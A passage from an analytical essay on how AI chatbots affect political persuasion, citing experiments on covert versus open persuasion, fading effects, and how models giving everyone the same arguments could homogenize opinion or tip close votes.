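One possible explanation, from persuasive-arguments theory, is that the later mentions repeated the first. The researchers suggest a simpler one, that a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained discussion. Fading probably also widened the gap between the two treatments, because the open conversation came right before the final questions. Among participants who had an opening for the subject to come up in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. Fading affects open persuasion too. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

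The experiment suggests that a model's default conclusion does little to change minds when it appears only in passing. It provides less evidence about users who ask a direct question about a policy and read a full answer. It also shows that models can write arguments for either side when instructed. If a model's default answers omit a minority conclusion, ordinary users won't encounter the case for it, but a campaign promoting it can prompt the same model to make that case at length.

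### One stock of arguments for everyone

Support that rests on a single argument should be easier to undermine, since opponents need only one good answer. If a leaflet convincingly answers the poverty argument, residents who knew only that argument have no reason left to support abolition, while those who also accept the price argument still have one. This is an inference, and umbrella protection weakens it. If preparing people to resist one argument also helps them resist others, opponents could make the price argument less persuasive without mentioning it.

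Experiments on moral reframing support the claim that a single reason persuades fewer kinds of people than several different reasons do, but the effects are modest and some replications have failed. The chatbot experiments don't test this claim, because none of them varied the number of distinct reasons while keeping the amount of information constant.

Giving everyone the same reasons could also make conversations between people less useful. Suppose five friends each ask a chatbot about library fines before they meet. If they get five different arguments, each friend can hear four new ones from the others. If they all get the poverty argument, they have nothing new to tell one another, and persuasive-arguments theory predicts that their discussion will change little. In the essays that Kim and colleagues collected, different models tend to give the same main argument, so the second case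 seems realistic.

However, a shared stock of arguments could keep people's opinions from diverging. In *Differentiation without Distancing*, Mäs and Flache (2013) use a computer model to show how a population can split into opposing camps because people talk mainly to those who agree with them, even if nobody wants to be different from anyone else. A discussion experiment with 96 participants confirmed that exchanging arguments can have this effect. A chatbot that gave both camps the same arguments for each side would work against the split, as the balanced briefings in deliberative polls are meant to do. To do this, it would have to keep the minority conclusion, but it would need only the most common reasons on each side.

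If the chatbot drops the minority conclusion, it pushes everyone in the same direction, so its effects don't partly cancel out the way those of human advocates with different views do. Even a shift of one percentage point could then decide a close vote. Velez and colleagues didn't test such a uniform push, because their chatbot argued against whatever each participant already believed.
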